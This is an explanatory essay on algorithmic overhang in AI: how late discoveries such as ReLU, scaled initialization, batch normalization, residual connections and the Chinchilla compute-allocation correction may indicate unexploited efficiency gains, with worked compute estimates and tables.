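# Late algorithmic discoveries and sudden efficiency gains as evidence of unexploited ideas in AI

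## What an algorithmic overhang is and how a late discovery could be evidence of one

An algorithmic overhang is a stock of undiscovered or unused improvements to AI methods that would work on computers and data already available. If the stock is large, AI systems could become much more capable, or much cheaper to build, without new chips. Further progress depends mostly on buying more computing power if the stock is small.

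Undiscovered ideas can't be counted, so the evidence for an overhang is indirect, and much of it is historical. Several techniques now used in almost every large AI system take only a line or two of code, and researchers could apparently have used them years earlier. Some cost reductions, such as those the Chinese company DeepSeek reported around the turn of 2025, were abrupt enough to suggest that there had been considerable room for improvement. Whether such cases are evidence of a large overhang today depends on what caused the delays.

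### How better methods substitute for computing power

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training starts from random parameters. A program feeds the network real text and computes the loss, a score for how badly the network predicted each next token. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with fresh text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so a network with one billion parameters that trains on twenty billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute.

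An algorithmic improvement is a change to this procedure that gets a better result from the same number of operations. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) count everything except compute as part of the algorithm: the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the rule for adjusting the parameters, and the split of the budget between a bigger network and more text. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, prefers the term "software progress" because better training data may account for much of the gain. A better way of filtering existing text fits the definition of an overhang, but text that nobody has yet collected does not.

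Better methods and more compute can substitute for each other because loss falls fairly predictably as training compute grows. Any given method needs a certain number of FLOP to reach each level of performance, and a better method needs fewer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes, and then criticizes, the conventional model, in which capability is the product of algorithmic quality and training compute, so doubling either has the same effect.

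This gives a common unit for very different inventions. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call it the compute-equivalent gain. For an improved model trained with compute C, they estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to match its performance. The gain is C′/C. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method at compute C. If f(C) is 5 for the run of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP above, the new method reaches the same loss with 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the developer can save the other four fifths of the compute or use it to train a better model.

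The two versions agree only when the gain is the same at every scale. Anson Ho, in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), notes that people often confuse the extra compute old methods need to match new ones with the compute new methods save in matching old ones. In the notation above, the ratio C′/C equals f(C′), which can differ from f(C). Because f varies for some inventions, a gain should be reported with its scale. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with the older LSTM design, they measured a gain of 7.9 at one loss level and 29 at a more demanding one.

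Substitution also has limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which, past a certain point, better algorithms don't raise capability until training compute increases. Separate gains also don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their individual estimates for the steps from the LSTM to a modern Transformer and got 21.7, but the measured gain from all the steps together was the 7.9 above. Multiplying the gains of many hypothetical ideas will therefore tend to overestimate an overhang.

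### What people mean by "overhang"

Writers use the term "algorithmic overhang" inconsistently. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from a forecasting project, uses its title term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. Since that is a surplus of hardware, an algorithmic overhang should be a surplus of algorithms. But writers on internet forums have used the phrase both for good algorithms that nobody has found and for hardware that sits idle or underused because the algorithms are poor. *Computing Overhang*, a forum's wiki entry, uses a third term for much the same situation, where new algorithms exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.

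In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, Zach Stein-Perlman reports that he asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. He prefers to use "compute overhang" to mean that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. That kind of overhang is about money and chips, so it could exist even if there were no good ideas left to find. Here, "algorithmic overhang" refers to the stock of improvements, not idle hardware.

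Stein-Perlman also raises a more serious difficulty. He argues that with arbitrarily good methods, developers could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so the existence of better methods in principle implies little. A commenter replied that the useful question is whether the field is one or a few "easy-to-find" insights away from a large efficiency gain. This seems right, and it means that the size of a stock of undiscovered improvements can only be defined relative to how hard people are looking for them. The commenter conceded that this makes the idea fuzzy, because even complete knowledge of every possible architecture would not reveal how long researchers will take to think of the good ones. Past discoveries are useful evidence because they show how long researchers have taken.

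### From a delay to a stock

It is reasonable to start out doubting that an algorithmic overhang exists, because many capable people are paid to look for these improvements. Epoch AI argues that innovations that would greatly raise performance at fixed training compute are probably hard to find, "otherwise, why haven't we found these innovations already?" The natural reply is to point to late discoveries, which appear to be cases in which capable people missed something valuable for years.

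1. A technique turned out to be valuable, and it was simple.
2. Everything it needed existed by year E.
3. Researchers found it, or began to use it widely, only in year D.
4. For D − E years, then, the field missed a simple and valuable improvement within its reach.
5. The field still works in much the same way, so similar techniques are probably waiting now.

Year E, the earliest feasible date, is the first year in which someone could have found the technique and shown that it worked, given the computers, data, tools and models of the time. Historians of technology also ask when older inventions first became feasible. *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, gives powered flight as an example. Engines with enough power for their weight appeared around 1880, which puts the earliest feasible date in the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers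 flew in 1903.

If useful ideas become feasible at a steady rate, the number waiting to be used at any moment equals that rate multiplied by the average wait, a relation that queueing theorists call Little's law. For example, if two ideas become feasible each year and wait five years on average, ten are waiting at any time. One long delay is therefore weak evidence of a large overhang, because the average also includes all the ideas that somebody picked up within months.

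The date E is the easiest thing to get wrong. Some people conclude from the aeolipile, a small steam turbine from antiquity, that Rome could have had steam power. In *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, cites an analysis that found James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque. Crawford had once described an early forerunner of the bicycle as wood and iron, both ancient materials, until a correspondent pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology. He concludes that anyone who says an invention could have come much earlier has to check every part, material and manufacturing process. Such claims are easier to test in machine learning than in the history of bicycles because a skeptic can rerun the old experiment on the old budget, although the person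 rerunning it already knows the answer.

A one-line change seems obvious in hindsight, after somebody has tried and discarded hundreds of others that did nothing. The researcher in year E had to guess which change to try, with which settings, and how long to persist after a bad first result. The wrong settings alone can hide a workable method. Gundlach and colleagues recall that researchers long considered SGD, a plain rule for updating parameters, inherently worse than the more elaborate Adam for training Transformers. A 2025 experiment found only a very small gap with the right settings. Even after following advice from that work, Gundlach's team measured a 1.67-fold gap in training efficiency and found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD training with larger batches of text.

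Hindsight weakens the argument less than it may seem to, because an idea can be hard to find and still be available. In a later essay, The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Crawford argues that a wait of many years for a recent invention is normal, because people must get the idea, free up time, find money and work through failures. That may explain the delay, but the ideas were still available and unused in the meantime, so they count towards the overhang however excusable the delay was. The difficulty does affect what it would take to exploit them. If each good idea lies among hundreds of bad ones, a clever outsider will not find them all quickly, but a system that can run hundreds of experiments cheaply might find many of them.

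The choice of cases can also mislead, because people write far more essays about inventions that came oddly late than about those that came on time. The remedy is to start from a broad list. Brian Potter tried this for technology in general, in work described on Marginal Revolution, using the AI model Claude to assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. The assessment found that most could not have, and that the stethoscope, general anesthesia and reinforced concrete were among the few that came very late. The individual dates deserve the same suspicion as any others, but the overall pattern is a reason not to generalize from famous examples.

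Famous cases also tend to be old. The factors that Crawford says shorten a delay include the amount of research effort, the speed of communication among researchers and the size of the reward, and all of these have increased enormously in AI. A technique that went unnoticed when few people trained neural networks may be a poor guide to what researchers are missing now, in a far larger and richer field.

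Selection can also bias the evidence in the opposite direction, because lists of inventions include only ideas that someone has found. If an idea became feasible in 2012 and is still unknown, its delay is already fourteen years, but no survey includes it. The longest delays are the most likely to be missing, so even a fair sample of completed discoveries can understate the typical delay.

### Three reasons for a delay

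Suppose that a technique really did come late, and that the dates hold up. What follows for the present still depends on the cause.

One possible cause is neglect. Researchers may have had the resources to test the technique, but nobody tried it seriously or followed it up. This explanation best supports a large overhang, because it implies that more people, or more automated effort, could find valuable techniques using existing hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used in training two recent language models and estimates that developers could have produced half of them without using more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Neglect is therefore possible, but the estimate doesn't show that researchers overlooked those innovations.

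A discovery may come late because of compute gating, meaning that nobody could find the technique, or see any benefit from it, until experiments of a certain size became affordable. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: a design might be worth a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Someone testing at the smaller size could easily drop it. Real cases can look worse. In the small experiments of *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), some techniques of this kind hurt performance at first and only drew level as the models grew. If gating explains most delays, then E was later than it looked and the field was not slow. Good ideas may still be undiscovered, but finding them will take more than cleverness, because someone has to pay for large experiments, including the many that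 fail.

The remaining possibility is that the technique needed something other than computing power that did not yet exist. Crawford wondered why navies took until the late 1700s to adopt signal flags, then learned that ships first had to carry telescopes for anyone to read the flags at a distance. In AI, the missing prerequisite may be a dataset, a software tool or a capable base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text. If a missing prerequisite explains an old delay, that delay implies little about how many unexploited ideas exist today, because the wait ended soon after the prerequisite arrived. The ideas to look for now would be those that the newest models and tools have just made workable, and each new generation of models would add more.

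A technique can be delayed for several reasons in turn. It might be impractical for ten years because there isn't enough computing power, then go unused for three more because nobody retries an idea that once failed. A history that gives only the years of the first proposal and of success would show a thirteen-year delay, but only the last three years are evidence that researchers overlook things they could already use.

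## Simple training techniques that arrived late: activation functions, initialization, normalization and skip connections

Between 2010 and 2015, researchers adopted four small changes that made deep neural networks much easier to train. Closely similar techniques existed for all four by the late 1990s, so they are good cases for checking whether researchers neglected useful ideas. It is harder to determine how large an experiment had to be before anyone could see the benefit.

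### Why deep networks were hard to train

A network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum s of the outputs of the layer below and applies a fixed function to it, called the activation function. In the 1980s a common choice was the sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

To adjust the weights, a program needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each one. Backpropagation computes these derivatives from the top layer down, using the chain rule. With one unit per layer and L layers, the derivative that reaches the bottom is a product with one factor for each layer:

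∂loss/∂x₀ = ∂loss/∂x_L × w_L σ′(s_L) × … × w₁ σ′(s₁)

The sigmoid's derivative, σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), is never more than 0.25. If the weights are close to 1, ten layers shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the lowest layers hardly learn. A unit with a large positive or negative sum is saturated, meaning that it is on a flat part of the curve, and its derivative is far smaller than 0.25. Large weights can instead make the product explode. In a real network the weights form matrices, but the result is similar. The gradient vanishes exponentially with depth if the weights are badly scaled or the units saturate, according to François Fleuret's course slides, *Parameter initialization*.

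The factor of a million overstates the problem in practice, because many researchers already used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), whose derivative reaches 1 at zero. Even so, few people managed to train networks with many layers until 2006, when unsupervised pre-training appeared. This elaborate workaround trained each layer in turn on unlabeled data before backpropagation began, and for several years it seemed necessary.

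### Rectified linear units

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(0, s). Its derivative is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, so the activation function does not shrink a signal that passes through active units. It also takes less computation than a sigmoid. Kunihiko Fukushima used the function in a 1969 model of vision, and a few studies of recurrent networks used it in the 1990s. In 2010 Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton reported good results with it in restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of network then popular for pre-training.

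Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, compared ReLU with tanh on four image datasets, mostly in networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units. Without pre-training, ReLU had the lower error on all four. The gap was small on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits (1.43% against 1.57%), and larger on NORB, a set of toy photographs (16.40% against 19.29%). Pre-training did not improve the ReLU networks on the two largest datasets.

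It seemed reasonable to avoid ReLU because it has a sharp corner at zero, and a unit that outputs zero passes no gradient back to earlier layers. Glorot and colleagues tested whether this hurt training by comparing ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of the same curve. Without pre-training, softplus did worse than ReLU on every dataset.

ReLUs came into general use in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues put them in every hidden layer of the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In their comparison, reproduced in Fleuret's *Rectifiers*, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error on a small-image dataset six times faster than one with tanh. In speech recognition, László Tóth used ReLUs to match the accuracy of pre-trained networks without pre-training. He noted in *Phone Recognition with Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that switching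 to ReLUs needed "only minimal changes" to existing code.

### Scaled random initialization

The size of the random starting weights determines whether signals fade as they pass through the network. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, calculated this effect for tanh units with inputs near zero, where the tanh curve is almost a straight line. A layer that receives n inputs multiplies the variance of the signal by n·Var(W), where Var(W) is the variance of the weights. The usual rule was to draw weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. Their variance is 1/(3n), so each layer cuts the signal's variance to a third. Over five layers, the variance falls by a factor of 243 and the typical size of the signal by a factor of about 16.

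They proposed Var(W) = 2/(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the numbers of units in the layers on either side of the weights. This is a compromise between preserving signals in the forward pass and derivatives in the backward pass. If the two layers have equal width, the only change from the old rule is a range √3 (about 1.73) times as wide.

In networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 tanh units, rescaling the initial weights reduced the error on a synthetic shape-recognition task from 27.15% to 15.60%, and on MNIST from 1.76% to 1.64%. A sigmoid network got 82.61% of the shapes wrong, only slightly better than the 89% expected from guessing among the nine classes. But a network using the softsign function, s/(1 + |s|), reached 16.27% with the old initialization. Changing the activation function and rescaling the weights largely fixed the same problem, so a count of missed ideas should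 not credit both with the full gain.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), a Microsoft paper, adapted the rule to ReLU. Since a ReLU sets about half its inputs to zero, it halves the mean square of the signal, and the weights need a variance of 2/n to compensate, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. Scaling by the number of inputs was an old idea. Yann LeCun's 1989 digit recognizer drew its initial weights from a range that depended on this number, and a 1998 guide to backpropagation that he co-wrote discussed how to choose that range. The 2010 paper added a clear analysis of what happens over many layers.

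### Batch and layer normalization

Initialization sets the scale of the signals only at the start. Normalization maintains it throughout training. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, took each small batch of training examples, computed the mean μ and variance v of every unit's weighted sum over the batch, and replaced the sum x with

y = γ(x − μ)/√(v + ε) + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β along with the other parameters, so the network can undo the normalization where that lowers the loss.

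Their test case was Inception, a leading image classifier at Google, which needed 31.0 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Normalization alone cut this to 13.3 million. When they also raised the learning rate fivefold and removed or weakened several older techniques, it took 2.1 million, about a fourteenth of the original number. The same learning rate made the original network's parameters overflow. Normalization alone therefore gave a 2.3-fold gain, and most of the rest came from settings that it made safe to use. Normalization also allowed a sigmoid version of Inception to reach 69.8% accuracy, whereas without it that version never did better than chance.

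Engineers had known since at least 1998 that a network trains faster if its inputs have zero mean and unit variance. But if a program normalizes the inner layers' signals between updates, an update can raise a unit's constant offset and the next normalization will subtract it again, so the offset grows forever while the loss stays the same. Ioffe and Szegedy saw models blow up this way in early experiments. They solved the problem by making the mean and variance calculations part of the network and differentiating through them.

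In 2016 Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton introduced layer normalization, which computes the mean and variance over all the units of a layer for a single example. It became standard in the Transformer. A year earlier, Ioffe and Szegedy had considered using statistics from single examples but decided against it because doing so discards the absolute scale of the signals.

### Residual connections

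A residual connection, or skip connection, adds the input of a block of layers to its output: y = F(x) + x, where F is usually two or three ordinary layers. The block's derivative is F′(x) + 1, so part of the gradient passes back through the block unchanged, however small F′ is.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that a plain 34-layer network had a higher error on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%), and that it was worse on its own training data too. In principle the deeper network could copy the shallower one and let the extra layers pass their input through, but training did not find that solution. Adding skip connections, which required no extra parameters, reduced the 34-layer error to 25.03% and left the 18-layer error almost unchanged at 27.88%. On the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the error of networks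 with skip connections fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.97% at 56 and 6.43% at 110.

The vanishing signal described above probably doesn't explain this result. The plain networks already had batch normalization, and He and colleagues checked that their gradients had healthy sizes. They guessed instead that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, though tripling the training time did not help.

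The idea had several forerunners. The LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, carries information forward through time by addition, controlled by learned gates. Textbooks of the 1990s described shortcuts from a network's input to its output. In May 2015, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber reported in *Highway Networks* that they had trained networks with hundreds of layers directly. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives their layer as y = H(x)·T(x) + x·C(x), where T and C are learned gates modeled on the LSTM's. Fixing both gates at 1 gives the residual connection, which was published seven months later and used in the network that won the 2015 ImageNet contest.

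### What the computers of the 1990s could have shown

How early each technique could have been discovered depends on the size of the experiment needed to reveal it. LeCun's 1989 recognizer trained for three days on a Sun workstation, using about 64,000 multiply-adds per image over 167,693 image presentations. Including the backward pass, training took 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, or roughly 250,000 FLOP per second. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) puts the growth of computing power per euro at a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. These figures give rough running times for later experiments, probably accurate to within a factor of several.

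| Experiment | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on the 1989 workstation | Time on a 1999 machine of the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 digit recognizer | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 3 days | 4 to 43 minutes |
| Batch normalization on MNIST, three layers of 100 sigmoid units | 1.8 × 10¹² | 12 weeks | 2 to 20 hours |
| Scaled initialization on the shape task, five layers of 1,000 units | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 190 years | 10 weeks to 2 years |
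| 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 800 years | 10 months to 8 years |

Batch normalization looks like the clearest case of neglect. The second row is Ioffe and Szegedy's own demonstration, in which the normalized network learned faster and ended up more accurate. A researcher could have finished it in about a week by 1992 to 1994, two decades before the technique appeared. The obstacles were easy to remove. Batch normalization does not work on a batch of one example, as *Normalization Propagation* (2016) points out, and LeCun's recognizer learned from one example at a time. The programmer also had to derive the extra derivatives by hand. In an interview quoted in Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*, LeCun recalled having to write backpropagation in Fortran or C.

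The full shape experiment on initialization needed too much compute for the 1989 machine, but diagnosing the problem needed very little. A forward and backward pass of one image through five layers of 1,000 units takes about 30 million FLOP, or two minutes on that machine. Anyone who printed the size of the derivatives at each layer would have seen them shrink, and Sepp Hochreiter described vanishing gradients in 1991. The earliest feasible date is therefore around 1990 and the delay is nearly twenty years, although a researcher at the time would have had to demonstrate the gain in accuracy on smaller networks.

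ReLU is a weaker example of a technique that arrived late. It could have been used as soon as backpropagation was available, but small networks barely benefit from it. One pass through MNIST with the three-layer network of Glorot and colleagues would have taken over a month in 1989 and between one and nine hours in 1999. With ReLU, that network made 14 fewer mistakes per 10,000 digits. The late 1990s is a fair estimate of when this benefit could first have been found, which implies a delay of ten to fifteen years.

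Residual connections mostly had to wait for more compute. A patient researcher in the mid-1990s could have used skip connections to make a very thin 50-layer network trainable, but it would probably have been no better than a shallow one, because great depth does not help much on small datasets. Even in 2015, a 1,202-layer residual network did worse on CIFAR-10 than a 110-layer one, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting, meaning that it fitted the quirks of its training images. Researchers also could not see the problem that residual connections solve until better initialization and normalization let such deep networks start learning at all. Residual connections appeared ten months after batch normalization.

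### Two experiments on old methods and old machines

Running times show what researchers could have tried, and two experiments suggest what they would have found. The first ran old methods on modern hardware, and the second used modern methods to train a very small network.

Cireşan and colleagues in Lugano trained plain tanh networks with ordinary backpropagation and no pre-training, on a graphics card that ran the training about 40 times faster than a standard processor. The networks had between two and nine hidden layers and up to 12 million weights. In each pass through MNIST, the researchers slightly rotated, stretched and bent all 60,000 training digits, so the networks rarely trained on the same image twice. The best network had five hidden layers and, after 114.5 hours of training, got 0.35% of the test digits wrong. The previous records, from more complex methods, were 0.39% and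 0.40%. The margin was only four digits in 10,000, but a plain network had not been expected to compete at all. A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reported in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* that several such networks voting together had reached 0.31%.

By the paper's ratios, the record run would have taken about six months on an ordinary processor of 2010 and ten years on one from the late 1990s. However, the networks fell below 1% error in under two hours on the graphics card, which corresponds to a little over two months on the late-1990s processor. A determined group could therefore have shown in about 1998 that deep plain networks work, though without setting a record.

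This test isolates the effect of hardware less well than it seems to, because the "old" method already had nearly the right initialization, whether by luck or experience. The group drew its starting weights from the range ±0.05, and Glorot and Bengio's formula gives ±0.055 for two neighboring layers of 1,000 units.

In the second experiment, in 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 recognizer, a network with 9,760 parameters. The original training data no longer exists, so he shrank MNIST digits to the old size and drew 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop. His copy made 82 mistakes on the test digits, while the original had made 102. He then changed the methods one after another, as someone with modern knowledge might have done in 1989.

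| Version | Training images | Mistakes out of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 7,291 | 82 |
| Modern loss function | 7,291 | 87 |
| Modern update rule (AdamW) as well | 7,291 | 72 |
| Random one-pixel shifts of the images, longer training | 7,291 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLU, still longer training | 7,291 | 32 |
| Rebuilt 1989 network, more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| All the modern methods, more data | 50,000 | 24 |

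Modern methods alone removed 61% of the mistakes, and seven times as much data alone removed 34%. Together they removed 71%, so the two gains overlap. The modern methods also required longer training, which would have stretched the original three days to nearly twelve. With so few mistakes, a change of ten or so could easily be chance. Karpathy also checked the test digits after every step, which makes the final figure look better than it should.

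This section's techniques contributed almost nothing to that gain. Replacing tanh with ReLU on its own made no substantial difference, and Karpathy judged that residual connections and normalization matter only in much larger networks. Most of the improvement came from shifting the images and from dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Both counteract overfitting, the main weakness of a network trained on 7,291 images. Shifting images by a pixel was possible in 1989, so it is as good an example of a missed improvement as the better-known techniques.

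### Hinton's diagnosis and the case for hardware

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper that made backpropagation popular, gave his own account in slides from January 2015, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*. By the 1990s most machine learning researchers had given up on the method, and in his words "we all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed." He gave four real reasons:

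1. The labeled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers initialized the weights in a stupid way.
4. They used the wrong type of non-linearity, meaning the activation function.

An online course by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, gives a milder version of this list, in which datasets were hundreds of times too small and computers thousands of times too slow. It keeps the complaint about initialization, adds that deep networks were too small, and leaves out the activation function. The two versions differ a thousandfold on computer speed, which suggests that the figures were impressions rather than measurements. Both lists nonetheless include mistakes that could be corrected without more data or better hardware.

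Others give hardware more of the credit. Cireşan and colleagues concluded from their record that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software." LeCun (2019) wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* that available hardware and software tools had greatly influenced progress in the field. Karpathy thought that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer to improve any further. The experiments support them on one important point: ReLU and residual connections help mainly in networks that nobody could train in 1990. The ImageNet contest's 1.2 million labeled photographs did not exist then either.

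Hardware does not explain why normalization of the inner layers arrived only in 2015, or why so few people checked the scale of their starting weights, but it does limit how much progress those delays prevented. If researchers had known all four techniques in 1995, they could have trained deeper networks, but they would have had little data on which depth helped and no fast way to train on it. The larger gains would probably have had to wait for graphics cards that were easy to program, which arrived with NVIDIA's CUDA language in 2007. By this estimate, the field lost roughly three to eight years of useful progress, much less than the twenty years that the dates of the ideas suggest.

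## The two-year error in dividing compute between model size and training data

Between January 2020 and March 2022, many developers of very large language models made them too big and trained them on too little text. Correcting the mistake required dividing the same compute differently, without any new technique. Researchers published both the wrong answer and the right one with their supporting experiments, so this delay is much easier to date and measure than those of the 1990s.

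### Scaling laws and the allocation problem

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data or compute grows. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found such laws in translation, language modeling, image processing and speech recognition. They were power laws, in which every doubling of the training data multiplies the error by the same factor. People already knew that bigger networks did better, but *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) points out that nobody had a formula for how much better. In 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted one that covered model size and dataset size together.

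Such a formula can tell a developer how to spend a budget. At six FLOP per parameter per token, N parameters and D tokens take C = 6ND, so on a fixed budget anyone who doubles the model has to halve the text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the final loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. Experiments supply the five constants. To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero, which gives

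αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters and 1% more text would reduce the loss by the same amount. Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b,

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the model and the text should grow at the same rate. If β is greater than α, the loss falls faster with data than with parameters, and the model should grow faster than the text. If a little extra text removes most of the data penalty, model size soon becomes the main limit, so most new compute should go to making the model larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a similar result in the earlier work looks like a contradiction at first.

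### The 2020 rule and the 2022 rule

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI studied how to divide compute between model size and training data, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that model size N should grow with compute C as C^0.73, and training data D as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Four months later OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Other companies built still larger models, and most of them also used about 300 billion tokens.

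Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and estimated the exponents in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for several lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave exponents of 0.50 for both N and D. Then they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size with the lowest loss (0.49 for N and 0.51 for D). Finally, they fitted the formula above to all the results (0.46 and 0.54). All three methods imply that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. The first two put the best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on 1.7.

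DeepMind used its own model Gopher as the test case. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also took much less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

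Chinchilla's advantage may not come entirely from how it divided compute. It also used a better update rule, AdamW, and kept a more precise copy of its weights, and these two changes clearly helped on their own in a test on a 680-million-parameter model. Using four times as much training text also raises the chance that the text included some test material. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a better-controlled test at 10²¹ FLOP, where the 2020 rule gave a model of about 4.7 billion parameters and theirs gave 2.8 billion. They trained both with the same settings, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

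### What the later rule would have meant for GPT-3

The 2022 paper also contained a mistake. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from one of the 2022 paper's figures by reading the positions and colors of the dots, and found that the published formula did not fit them. The formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the original paper's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication added to the error. The 2022 paper also reported a margin of error so narrow that justifying it would have taken roughly 600,000 training runs.

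The corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which bring the third method into line with the others. The formula can now be applied to GPT-3. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, training took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The constants give G = 0.12 and a = 0.513, so the best use of that compute would have been

- N ≈ 53 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size
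- D = C/(6N) ≈ 990 billion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3 used

The predicted loss is 1.992 for this model and 2.009 for one with GPT-3's proportions. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that even a small reduction takes much more of it. With the best split, the part of the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^−0.178. That part is 0.1914 for GPT-3 and 0.1752 for the better model, so GPT-3 used (0.1914/0.1752)^(1/0.178), or about 1.6, times the compute needed to reach its loss. A model with 41 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens would have matched GPT-3's loss.

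The same calculation for other models shows the waste growing as developers spent more.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute used ÷ compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 1.0 |

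These factors are rough because the constants are uncertain and come from DeepMind's data, not the text the other companies used. GPT-3 was also less lopsided than the 2020 rule recommended. For the same compute, the rule gives a model with about 310 billion parameters trained on 170 billion tokens, for a waste factor of 2.9. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain.

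### Why developers now use more text than the rule

The 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. If a developer halves the 53-billion-parameter model above and wants the same loss, then by the formula the smaller model needs about 2.5 trillion training tokens, or 94 per parameter, and 26% more training compute. Processing a token takes about 2N FLOP, so the smaller model takes half as much compute to run. These savings offset the extra training compute after about 1.5 trillion tokens of use, which a popular service can easily reach.

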